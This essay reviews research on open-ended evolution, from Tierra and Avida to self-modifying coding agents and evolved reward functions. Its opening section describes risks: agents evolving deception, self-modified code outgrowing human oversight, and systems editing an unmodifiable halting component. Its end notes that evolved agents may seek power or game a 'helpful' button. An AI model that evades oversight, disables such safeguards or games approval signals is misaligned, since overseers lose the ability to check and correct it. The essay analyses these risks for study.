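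*AI-GAs* describes several ways this approach could go wrong. Researchers might unknowingly combine the right ingredients and discover only afterwards that they had started a runaway process. Clune thought this unlikely soon, but more likely with an AI-GA than with a system that people build piece by piece. The agents might also acquire bad values from their environments. In a simulated world where agents compete to survive, deception and violence may help them do so, and a laboratory would have a reason to build such a world if it believed this was the fastest route to general AI. If the simulated agents could suffer, the process might also cause a great deal of suffering, as evolution did.

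Zhang and colleagues also describe a risk specific to self-modification, which is that after many rounds of changes, an agent's code may become too complicated for people to understand or oversee. If the benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, the agents may also drift further from what people want with each generation.

An unpredictable result isn't necessarily dangerous. No one can predict POET's next obstacle course, but that does no harm. An AI system's next proof is also unpredictable, but a computer can check it in Lean. The argument that unpredictability is dangerous is strongest when the result can act in the world and there is no easy way to test for the harm it might do, as with a new AI agent.

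One reply is that people can steer the search, as Picbreeder's visitors did with every click. Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness relative to an observer, so a system is open-ended for a person only if that person can learn from what it produces. Anyone who wants a system to be open-ended for its supervisors therefore has a reason to keep its products understandable to them.

This helps, but the same definition also requires that something harder to predict will come later, whatever the supervisors know today. They may understand each agent after studying it, but too late to prevent what it did. Their time is also limited. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 agents in about two weeks, few enough for a person to read every change in the complete record that Zhang and colleagues kept for that purpose. A system that made 80,000 agents would have to leave most of the reading to other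 AI systems. Zhang and colleagues also ran their agents in isolation with strict time limits, and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

Clune hopes to use open-ended search for this checking, and points to existing methods that search for surprising abilities and failures in language models. Clune also argues that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those who build it. The argument for using open-ended search is stronger because researchers can test it by planting faults and counting how many the search finds. The argument for building self-improving AI assumes that a well-funded new company won't make the technology arrive sooner and leave less time to make it safe.

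Zhang and colleagues suggest another safeguard: a component that evaluates the rest of the system, can halt it, and can't be modified. A designer would have to write that component and prevent systems like Hyperagents, which can edit their own procedure for improvement, from modifying it.

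## Tierra and Avida: digital evolution with and without set rewards

The Darwin Gödel Machine scores its agents on a benchmark, but organisms in nature evolve without such a score. Since about 1990, artificial-life researchers have tried to imitate biological evolution more closely by writing programs that copy themselves and compete for space in a computer's memory.

### Selection without a score

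In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, the candidates contain no instructions for copying themselves, so the designer needs a fitness function to decide which ones to copy.

Suppose instead that a computer's memory has room for ten programs, each of which can copy itself, and the oldest disappears whenever a new one needs space. A program that copies itself in 80 steps will soon outnumber one that takes 100. Biologists would call the faster program "fitter", meaning only that it leaves more offspring. This is natural selection without a fitness function, because nobody has to calculate a score for each program.

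In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) argued that evolution is more creative when programs copy themselves. If the simulator does the copying, its designer must also set the rule for selection. Programs that copy themselves may evolve ways to exploit one another that the designer would never have thought of.

### Tierra

Ray's Tierra is a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single hand-written program, the "ancestor", which was 80 instructions long and could only reproduce. It located its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved that much memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Each copy got its own simulated processor. Once the memory was 80% full, a "reaper" began removing programs, usually the oldest, though it removed programs that made many errors sooner. Tierra also occasionally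 made random changes to the programs.

Parasites were possible in Tierra because a program could run the code in another's memory, though it could not write over it. Programs found parts of their own code by searching for short patterns. In the ancestor, the pattern at the start of the copying routine differed by one digit from the pattern at the end of the program, so a single mutation could make them the same. The mutant then measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only the first 45. Its offspring had no copying routine, but they could reproduce by running a neighbour's.

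Other kinds of program followed:

| Program | Length | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself, while 45-instruction parasites died out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine, even among resistant hosts |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copied itself, and made parasites' processors copy it too |
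| "Social" program | 61 | Copied itself only when next to similar programs |
| "Cheater" | 27 | Took over processors as they passed between social programs |

Ray had not programmed any of these relationships. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger.

Ray set no target, but Tierra's rules still favoured some programs over others. If Ray gave every program the same processor time, one with 40 instructions could copy itself about twice as often as one with 80. This advantage disappeared if he made a program's time proportional to its length. He also designed Tierra's language, with its 32 instructions and its search for patterns, so that mutated programs would often still work.

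The longest runs used the rule that favours neither short nor long programs. Most programs stayed close to the ancestor's length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then took over within another one or two million executed instructions. The most common lengths kept changing after that, but Ray never saw a population settle at much longer or shorter lengths. Two populations moved towards longer programs and soon died out, probably because each copy then contained too many mutations.

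This levelling-off suggests that removing the fitness function is not enough to keep evolution going indefinitely. It does not prove that Tierra had nothing new left to produce, because length is only a rough guide to novelty and no run went beyond 2.86 billion instructions.

### Avida and the rewards for simpler functions

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, also uses programs that copy themselves, but it can give them extra processing time for doing calculations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but not do any of the rewarded calculations.

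The calculations were nine logic functions on strings of binary digits. The hardest, EQU, gives a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, "nand", which gives 0 if both digits are 1 and gives 1 otherwise, so a program has to build every other function by combining nands.

| Function | Fewest nands needed | Processing time multiplied by |
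|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply, so a program that performs NOT, AND and EQU gets 2 × 4 × 32 = 256 times as much processing time as one of the same length that performs none of the nine. Avida therefore mixes the two kinds of selection. A program still has to copy itself to leave offspring, but the designers decide what will help it copy itself faster.

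Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Rewarded functions | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed to evolve EQU because it needs many instructions to work together, even though they produced more different programs on average than those in the first row (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Lenski and colleagues closely examined one population in which the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. Without rewards for the simpler functions, selection did not favor keeping such instructions.

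Even with every function rewarded, fitness did not rise steadily on the way to EQU. In the same population, the mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that earlier mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, it could no longer do so.

A designer who wants a particular complex ability therefore takes a big risk by rewarding nothing else, but does not need to know the exact route to it. Lenski and colleagues tried leaving out each of the eight simpler functions, and each possible pair, and EQU still evolved at least once in every case. They did not test leaving out three to seven, so the experiment does not show how many a population can do without.

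Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding functions that lead to EQU. They reply that evolutionary theory requires the intermediate stages to be useful. This is a good answer to doubts that natural selection can produce complex features, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to do without a designer, because the designers made those stages useful. In nature, a light-sensitive patch of skin can help an animal without anyone deciding to reward it.

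The experiment also does not show whether EQU could have evolved without these rewards under a different selection rule. Novelty search, for example, might have kept programs that performed AND simply because they were unusual.

### Measuring whether evolution keeps going

Parasites are easy to recognise as something new, but researchers also want a general test of whether a system is still producing useful novelty. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed measuring how long innovations last. They attach a counter to each component, which may be a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species. The counter $a_i$ rises by 1 at every time step in which component $i$ exists. The system's total activity is the sum over the components that exist now:

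$$A_{\text{cum}}(t) = \sum_{i\ \text{present at}\ t} a_i(t)$$

Suppose three genes have existed for 5, 3 and 1 steps, for a total of 9. In the next step, the second gene dies out and a new one appears. The counters are now 6, 2 and 1, so the total is still 9. If the second gene had also survived, the total would have risen to 13.

A useless gene can also survive by luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore compare an artificial system with a "shadow" that has the same number of births and deaths, but in which the individuals that reproduce or die are picked at random. Evolution counts as unbounded if total activity keeps growing and new components keep lasting long enough to suggest that they are useful. The fossil record passed this test, but Echo, John Holland's well-known simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate, did not.

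Geb was the first artificial system to pass the test for unbounded evolutionary dynamics. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006) describes it as a grid of 400 squares where agents controlled by evolved neural networks move, mate and kill one another. No score decides which agents reproduce. In every run, the first species to dominate turned in circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time.

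After Geb passed the test, Channon looked for faults in the test and found two. First, the shadow gradually becomes so different from the real population that comparing them means little, so Channon reset it to match the real population every 1,000 steps. Second, the test uses the mean activity, which a single old gene can raise. If one gene has a count of 1,000,000 and nine have counts of 100, the mean is 100,090 although the typical gene is recent. Channon used the median instead, which in this example is 100. Geb also passed this stricter test in 15 of 20 runs. In the other five, the agents effectively died out or stopped reproducing.

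Researchers still dispute what Geb's success shows. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, note disagreement about whether a gene's survival shows that it is useful. They also doubt that unbounded adaptation is the same as the explosion of complexity seen on Earth. Geb's results give this doubt some support, because the number of different components stayed within a limit, whereas in the fossil record it kept growing. Channon also concedes that it is impossible in practice to identify Geb's new behaviours as they emerge, so Geb may not be open-ended for a human observer in Hughes and colleagues' sense.

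In the test's favour, Channon reports that Stout and Spector tried to pass the revised version with deliberately unlifelike systems and failed. But no such test can settle the question completely, because a line still rising after eight million steps may level off later.

Channon (2024), in *A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, later combined five methods of analysis into one procedure. "Tokyo type 1" means that a system keeps producing useful novelty and growing in complexity. de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied the first three steps to a world where agents eat one another and clone themselves. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 of 20 runs, but no run passed once they subtracted the activity of a shadow, so the growth was not evidence of adaptation. They judged the graphs by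 eye and counted each value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as a separate gene. They think the result might differ if they tracked whole individuals or species instead.

### Four proposed conditions

Soros and Stanley asked what a world needs for open-ended evolution to happen at all. They proposed four necessary conditions:

1. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and it must not be trivial. On Earth, an organism has to build and maintain working reproductive machinery.
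2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion. Giraffes, for example, could evolve only after there were trees.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. There must be no fixed limit, in principle, on how large and complex individuals can become.

The first condition is a pass mark like POET's. Soros and Stanley do not claim the four conditions are sufficient, so evolution in a world that meets them all could still level off.

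They tested the second condition in Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures. Each creature starts at the centre and has one chance to "plant" itself. If its colours are close enough to those it senses where it tries to plant, it stays there permanently and can reproduce. At first, creatures can plant only at the coloured border. As they do, their bodies add new patches of colour where others can plant.

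For comparison, Soros and Stanley ran a version in which the creatures couldn't sense one another, so no creature's body could provide a new place to plant. They ran each version ten times, for 50,000 reproductions. The population spread to new places and developed new colours in every normal run but in none of the comparison runs. The creatures' positions also varied two to three times as much in the normal runs.

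This is weak support for the second condition. Creatures that can't sense one another have fewer places to plant, so it's not surprising that they spread less. More varied movement over 50,000 reproductions also doesn't show that the variety would keep growing. The experiment didn't test the other three conditions.

Chromaria has no fitness function, but its designers wrote the colour-matching rule, bred the first bodies by hand and used novelty search to find a first creature that could plant itself. They also had to choose how strict the rule should be. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, later treated strictness as a way to control the speed and open-endedness of evolution.

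### Self-copying programs from random code

If reproduction requires meeting a criterion, evolution can't begin until something meets it. Ray and the designers of Avida solved this problem by writing the first self-copying program themselves. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with random characters instead:

1. They filled 131,072 short programs with 64 random characters each. Ten of the 256 possible characters were instructions. The rest had no effect when run, although a program could use them as data.
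2. The system picked two programs at random, joined them end to end and ran them as one. The instructions could change or copy characters anywhere in the joined program.
3. It split the result into two programs of 64 characters and put them back.

The system never added, removed or scored programs. But if one program happened to copy itself over another, there were then two copies of it, and each could overwrite other programs. In 40% of 1,000 runs, stable self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds. They arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other, and random mutation wasn't necessary.

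Here the experimenters left all selection to the world, including that of the first replicator, but they chose the world, and that choice mattered. Two of the ten instructions copy a character, which is most of what a self-copying program has to do. Self-copying programs are also possible in SUBLEQ, a language with a single type of instruction, but none arose in the experiments. The shortest ones that people have written in SUBLEQ-like languages are much longer than those in the ten-instruction language. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the interpreter stays fixed, so the programs can change everything about themselves except what each instruction does.

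Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that more complex behaviour continued to emerge after the first replicators. We can't tell from this whether such a system would level off as Tierra did.

### Bringing in language and image models

Other researchers have gone back to choosing the results they want, with a trained model as the judge. *Automated Search for Artificial Life*, or ASAL, comes from *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024). It searches through the settings of simulations such as Lenia, in which smooth patterns move and interact somewhat like cells. A model trained on images and text evaluates a video of each simulation. ASAL can look for three things:

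- simulations that match a description, such as "a cell dividing";
- simulations that keep producing something new over time;
- a collection of simulations that differ from one another.

For the first of these, the model turns both the description and the simulation's images into lists of numbers, and the search adjusts the settings to bring the two lists closer. The search found previously unseen forms in Lenia and in Boids, a simulation of flocking.

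ASAL brings back selection by a judge, in this case a model trained on people's pictures and captions. The model selects which simulations to keep, while each simulation's own rules determine which patterns survive inside it. Even when nobody writes a target, the model's description of behaviour determines what counts as new.

*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a second model, Gemma-3, to propose the next description for ASAL to match. People no longer need to write each target, but human-trained models now set the targets and judge the results.

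*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the selection to the simulated world. It uses a language model to write and revise programs called warriors for the game Core War. The warriors share a computer's memory, and one wins by crashing all the others. The goal of each round is to find a warrior that does well against all those from earlier rounds.

In 1991, Ray thought Core War programs were unlikely to evolve. Because their instructions contain numbers, there are about $10^{11}$ possible instructions, compared with 32 in Tierra, so almost any random change breaks a program. A language model trained on human code can presumably make working changes more often than random mutation does.

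The fights determine a warrior's score, so no model has to judge whether the warrior is interesting. But the score is still a fitness function, because the search keeps the warriors that win under rules people wrote. Tierra's programs, by contrast, stay in the population by copying themselves. The human-derived model affects evolution at a different point, by determining which variations the search tries.

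Kumar and colleagues found that the warriors became more robust against opponents in general. Although the opponents kept changing, warriors from independent runs also became more alike in behaviour. An endless contest can therefore keep producing stronger programs without making them more varied.

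## Evolving the reward itself: whether a fitness criterion could be enough

Unlike the programs in Tierra, animals learn during their lives, partly from pleasures and pains that evolution gave them. This suggests that a designer could supply only a measure of success over a whole lifetime and let a search find the rewards that best help an agent learn to succeed. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formalized this idea.

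### The best reward for a given learner

The framework has two levels. On the inner level, an agent learns from a reward function $r$ in the usual way. On the outer level, a fitness function $F$ scores the agent's whole life. The agent never receives this score. The best reward is the one whose learners get the highest fitness on average:

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r), E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

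Here $A$ is the agent, including its learning algorithm, and $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of candidate rewards. $P$ is a distribution over environments $E$, and $h$ is the history of one agent's life in one environment. Suppose fitness is the number of meals and two worlds are equally likely. A reward that leads to 10 meals in the first world and 2 in the second has an average fitness of 6. A reward that leads to 5 and 9 is better, because its average is 7.

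*MLREF* later used the same outer structure to choose among rewards written by language models. Singh and colleagues were more interested in what the winning rewards look like. The obvious candidate is to reward fitness itself, for example by giving a reward for each meal. If the search includes that candidate, the best reward will do at least as well and can do much better.

### Two boxes of food

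*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) describes an experiment in a six-by-six grid with inner walls and a box in each of two corners. The corners differ from world to world but stay the same throughout an agent's life. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat on the next step or the food escapes. An open box then has a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of meals in 10,000 steps.

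The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. Each gave a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes.

| State | Best reward found | Best reward based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
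| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The best reward function rewards the agent for opening a box, before it has eaten anything. Agents with this reward function learned to run back and forth and eat from both boxes, while agents rewarded for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Running back and forth is more efficient because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box takes fewer.

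In a second version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. No reward could raise fitness during that time. Agents with the best reward opened the boxes anyway, so when food appeared they had already learned where to go and what to do. Singh and colleagues compare this to childhood play.

A reward for such behaviour can also be too strong. Some rewards made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat. The 2009 paper reports a similar balance in a world with food and water, where only eating raised fitness but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards there, and all those that beat the best eating-based reward penalised thirst. The best results came with a penalty of 0.04. Some other rewards made not being thirsty so attractive that agents ate too little.

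### Why limited learners need other rewards

An agent with unlimited time and a perfect understanding of its world could work out that opening boxes leads to meals. Real agents have short lives, poor senses and simple learning algorithms, and a well-chosen reward can make up for these limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis therefore treat the agent's reward as something to choose separately from the designer's goal in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*.

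A second experiment in the boxes paper shows how large the effect can be. The world has three short dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. The agent can see the worm only from the same square. After each meal, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent plans as if its current observation told it everything relevant, so it expects worms where it found them before. Its reward is

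$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right),$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The search chose the two weights.

| Reward | Weight on eating, $\beta_F$ | Weight on neglected actions, $\beta_c$ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
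| None, so the agent acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than an agent that moved at random. The best reward put most of its weight on actions the agent had not taken recently, which made the agent search the corridors systematically.

The fitness function counted only worms, so in this sense a drive like curiosity emerged without anyone asking for it. But the researchers had designed the set of possible rewards to allow for it. They included the term for neglected actions because they expected it to encourage systematic exploration, and the state of the boxes so that a reward could encourage play. The search found that these ingredients were useful and how much of each to use, but it couldn't have found curiosity in a set of rewards that didn't contain it.

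### Inherited values and learned learning rules

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman used a simulation to show how evolution might shape an agent's values without anyone comparing average scores. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt it in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The simulated world is a grid with plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Each agent inherits two neural networks. The evaluation network rates the agent's situation and stays fixed throughout the agent's life. The action network chooses moves and learns from the ratings, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat a move that is followed by a higher rating.

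Suppose an agent inherits an evaluation network that rates the sight of a carnivore highly. The agent will learn to approach carnivores and will probably die before it reproduces. Bad values therefore tend to disappear without anyone scoring them.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each version 4,000 times and recorded how long the population lasted, up to a limit of 2,000 steps.

| What could change | Average survival in steps |
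|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 |
| Neither (random moves) | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Adding evolution to learning raised survival by about 60 steps, but evolution alone did worse than random movement. Runs this short give evolution little time, so they are a poor test of what it could eventually do. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of if-then rules, while keeping both learning and evolution, raised survival by another 202 steps. In this test, the kind of controller people chose mattered more than whether its values evolved.

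An agent may not need a reward signal. *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems* (2020) describes networks that never received one, though they could see a bright square that marked each reward. The fitness function counted the rewards they reached. The networks evolved to explore and find the square, and some had neurons that responded to it. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) suggests how evolution could reduce an animal's dependence on rewards. A mutation lets information other than rewards affect learning, selection keeps the mutation if it helps, and such changes accumulate.

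A search can also find the rule by which an agent learns. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) still called it an open question whether a program could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts, such as estimates of future reward. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) reported much stronger results in *Nature*. In their method, a neural network replaces the hand-written formula that determines how an agent changes after each experience. Many agents learn with this network in different environments, and an outer process adjusts the network to improve their performance.

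The researchers trained one version of the rule on 57 Atari games, and it also worked well on two collections of tasks it had not been trained on. Rules performed better when they were trained on more environments and more varied ones. The agents made predictions whose meaning no one had defined in advance, and some of these anticipated events such as large rewards. But Oh and colleagues still started with games that had rewards built in, and searched for a learning rule to use with them. Singh and colleagues had searched for the reward itself, using a fixed learning rule.

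### Who chooses the fitness function?

Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, notes that the reward usually comes from a function that a person has programmed. If a search evolves the reward, a person programs the fitness function instead. Another search could perhaps find the fitness function, but it would need its own measure of which fitness function was best, and someone would have to supply that measure.

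Evolving the reward still saves the designer work. "Count the meals" is one short rule, while the best reward in the boxes experiment has seven values that few people would have guessed. But the designer must still choose the agent, the set of possible rewards and the environments. Singh and colleagues set the chance of a box closing so that the agent would eat more by moving between the boxes. If an open box had a 50% chance of closing at each step, it would stay open for only two steps on average, and the agent would do better to wait beside it. The fitness function would be the same, but there would be much less reason to reward the agent for visiting both boxes.

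### Survival as the criterion

One reply is that nobody has to choose survival as the criterion when agents copy themselves and compete for limited resources, as Tierra's programs did. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) write in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that the fitness function in such an environment "is not defined anywhere". The regress then ends with a fact about which individuals persist, so nobody has to justify a further score.

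*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) combines this kind of selection with learning. Simulated animals eat plants, reproduce and learn from rewards. They inherit the strength of each reward and an expectation of how much of it they will receive, and they pass both on after updating them through their own experience. Without any instruction to survive, the population gave up a harmful behaviour that its rewards had at first encouraged.

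But in a simulation, someone writes the physics, which determines what it takes to survive. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's world, an agent can store 100 units of energy and each move uses 0.3, so a full agent can make about 333 moves before it starves. If each move used 5 units, it could make only 20. Survival is the criterion in both versions, but the first gives an agent time to explore and the second favours agents that stay close to plants. Bailey also had to set how much energy agents use, the list of possible actions and the rule for updating rewards.

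This rejoinder is correct, but a penalty for moving is not a goal with a way of scoring success. It makes some ways of living harder and leaves the rest open. Ray wrote the rules that made Tierra's parasites possible, but he didn't ask for parasites. Designers have much tighter control when they set up the world to favour a particular behaviour, as with the boxes.

Agents also learn slowly from survival alone, because they can do thousands of things before they die or reproduce. Abrantes and colleagues therefore rewarded agents for the survival and reproduction of their genes, including copies carried by relatives. In two simple worlds, these agents became better at surviving and reproducing than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm. The researchers joke that such a reward is "given by God", since only someone outside a simulation could provide it. However, writing survival down as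 a reward makes it an objective that somebody chose.

Whether survival is enough also depends on the purpose, which might be an endless supply of new things, a general intelligence, or a system that is useful to people. A criterion could be enough for one of these but not for the others.

### Enough for endless novelty?

Evolution in Tierra levelled off even though only its own rules decided which programs survived. A richer world might have kept evolving for longer. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued that the problem is more fundamental, because no algorithm can do what organisms do.

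Their argument is about affordances, the opportunities that things offer a particular organism. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. There seems to be no complete list of its uses, and no rule for deriving the next one from those already known. An algorithm, they argue, can only search and recombine possibilities within a space that somebody has defined in advance. They conclude that algorithms alone can't produce truly open-ended evolution or general intelligence.

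One reply is that a fixed set of symbols can have uses that nobody listed in advance. Every program in Tierra is built from 32 instructions, but parasites reproduced by running a neighbour's copying routine, which Ray had not listed as a possible use of those instructions. They were already doing this before Ray noticed them, even if, as a defender of the argument could say, it took a human observer to recognise the use as new. Every proof in Lean also lies in a space that people defined in advance, and AI systems have found proofs there that mathematicians had sought for generations.

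Another reply is that if a computer can simulate the physics of an organism closely enough, the simulated organism should discover the same uses for a screwdriver as the real one. Roli and colleagues would answer that real organisms build and maintain themselves, which gives them goals of their own. That difference may be important, but it concerns where goals come from. Showing that an algorithm can't find new uses for things would need a separate argument.

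The argument is more convincing when applied to particular simulations. If the programmer gives a simulated screwdriver a shape and a weight but no electrical properties, no agent will ever use it to short-circuit a battery. POET reached a similar limit when it ran out of obstacles. A robot in the real world would not have this limit, though it could still miss uses that its sensors can't detect.

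### Enough for general intelligence?

Natural selection produced human intelligence, so survival alone has been a sufficient criterion at least once. Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms relies on this. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain that it may be weak evidence because of an observer selection effect. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets that have life, everyone who asked how likely that was would live on a planet where it had happened, and could not have observed a failure.

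How far this weakens the evidence depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. All of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, so finding yourself on one is no evidence of how rare such planets are. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour hypotheses under which more observers exist. If you started by giving equal odds to intelligence being easy to evolve and extremely hard to evolve, this second assumption could make the easy case about $10^{1000}$ times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

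People who reject the self-indication assumption can look for evidence in facts that our own existence does not guarantee. Octopuses use tools and learn in complex ways, but their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also evolved impressive intelligence separately. These cases suggest that several of the steps towards human intelligence are not extraordinarily difficult. However, all these animals inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, so they can't show how lucky that earlier step was. None of them reached human-level intelligence, either. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the self-indication assumption, the evidence rules out many ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but not all of them.

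Even if evolution would reliably succeed, someone would have to pay for the computation. Shulman and Bostrom start with a rough count of $10^{25}$ neurons alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects, and a billion years of nervous systems. Simulating one neuron takes between about 1 and $10^{10}$ operations per second, depending on the detail. To fit the billion years into one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than nature. They give the result as $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second, although their own figures put the lower end at

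$$10^{25} \times 1 \times 10^{9} = 10^{34}.$$

The fastest supercomputer at the time reached $10^{16}$. The estimate covers only brains, not the bodies or the world around them. It also assumes that simulating Earth's evolution once would be enough to produce intelligence. If intelligence is rare even on planets with life, a simulation might have to repeat the whole process many times.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used a similar estimate in a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Cotra estimated that evolution performed about $10^{41}$ operations. The corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range comes to about $3 \times 10^{41}$ over a year, so the two roughly agree. Cotra gave only a tenth of the forecast's weight to the possibility that AI would need this much computation, and in 2022 moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2040. AI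 has since advanced mostly by learning from human data, without anyone replaying evolution. The figure is now more useful for estimating how much computation replaying evolution would take than for predicting when general AI will arrive.

The computation required might be much smaller, because natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence. Large brains use energy and take time to mature, and in a very dangerous world an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Shulman and Bostrom say that a designer who avoided such inefficiencies might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody knows which.

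Their suggestions for reducing the computation, however, include a series of gradually harder intelligence tests and an environment designed to favour abstract reasoning. Bare survival may be enough for general intelligence in principle, but the most obvious ways to make this approach practical require a designer to choose tasks and environments.

### Enough for usefulness to people?

An evolved agent's reward does not have to match the criterion that produced the agent. The agent in the corridors gets a reward of 0.147 for a meal and $0.989 \times 0.9$, or about 0.89, for an action it hasn't taken for ten steps. If worms began to appear in the same place every time, staying there would bring more meals, but the agent would still have a strong incentive to leave and explore, because its reward suited the worlds in which the search had tested it.

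Abrantes and colleagues point out that in an evolving population, each agent's fitness depends partly on how the others behave. As the others evolve, rewards that used to lead to survival may stop doing so, and there may be no final reward for evolution to settle on.

Matching an agent's goals perfectly to its fitness would not make it useful to people either. An agent that cared only about copying itself would help someone only when that led to more copies. *The Selfish Machine* reasons that aliens shaped by natural selection might be selfish, competitive and hungry for power, because altruism and cooperation evolve only under particular conditions. Those conditions do occur. For example, animals often help relatives, who carry many of the same genes. But agents would not help people in this way unless the simulated world were somehow set up so that helping people led to more copies.

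A designer could arrange this by letting only helpful agents reproduce, much as people bred dogs for herding and guarding. Survival alone would then no longer be the criterion, because someone would have to decide what counted as helpful. This would not guarantee the right goals. If agents reproduced whenever a person pressed a button marked "helpful", selection would favour a drive to help only where helping was the easiest way to get the button pressed.
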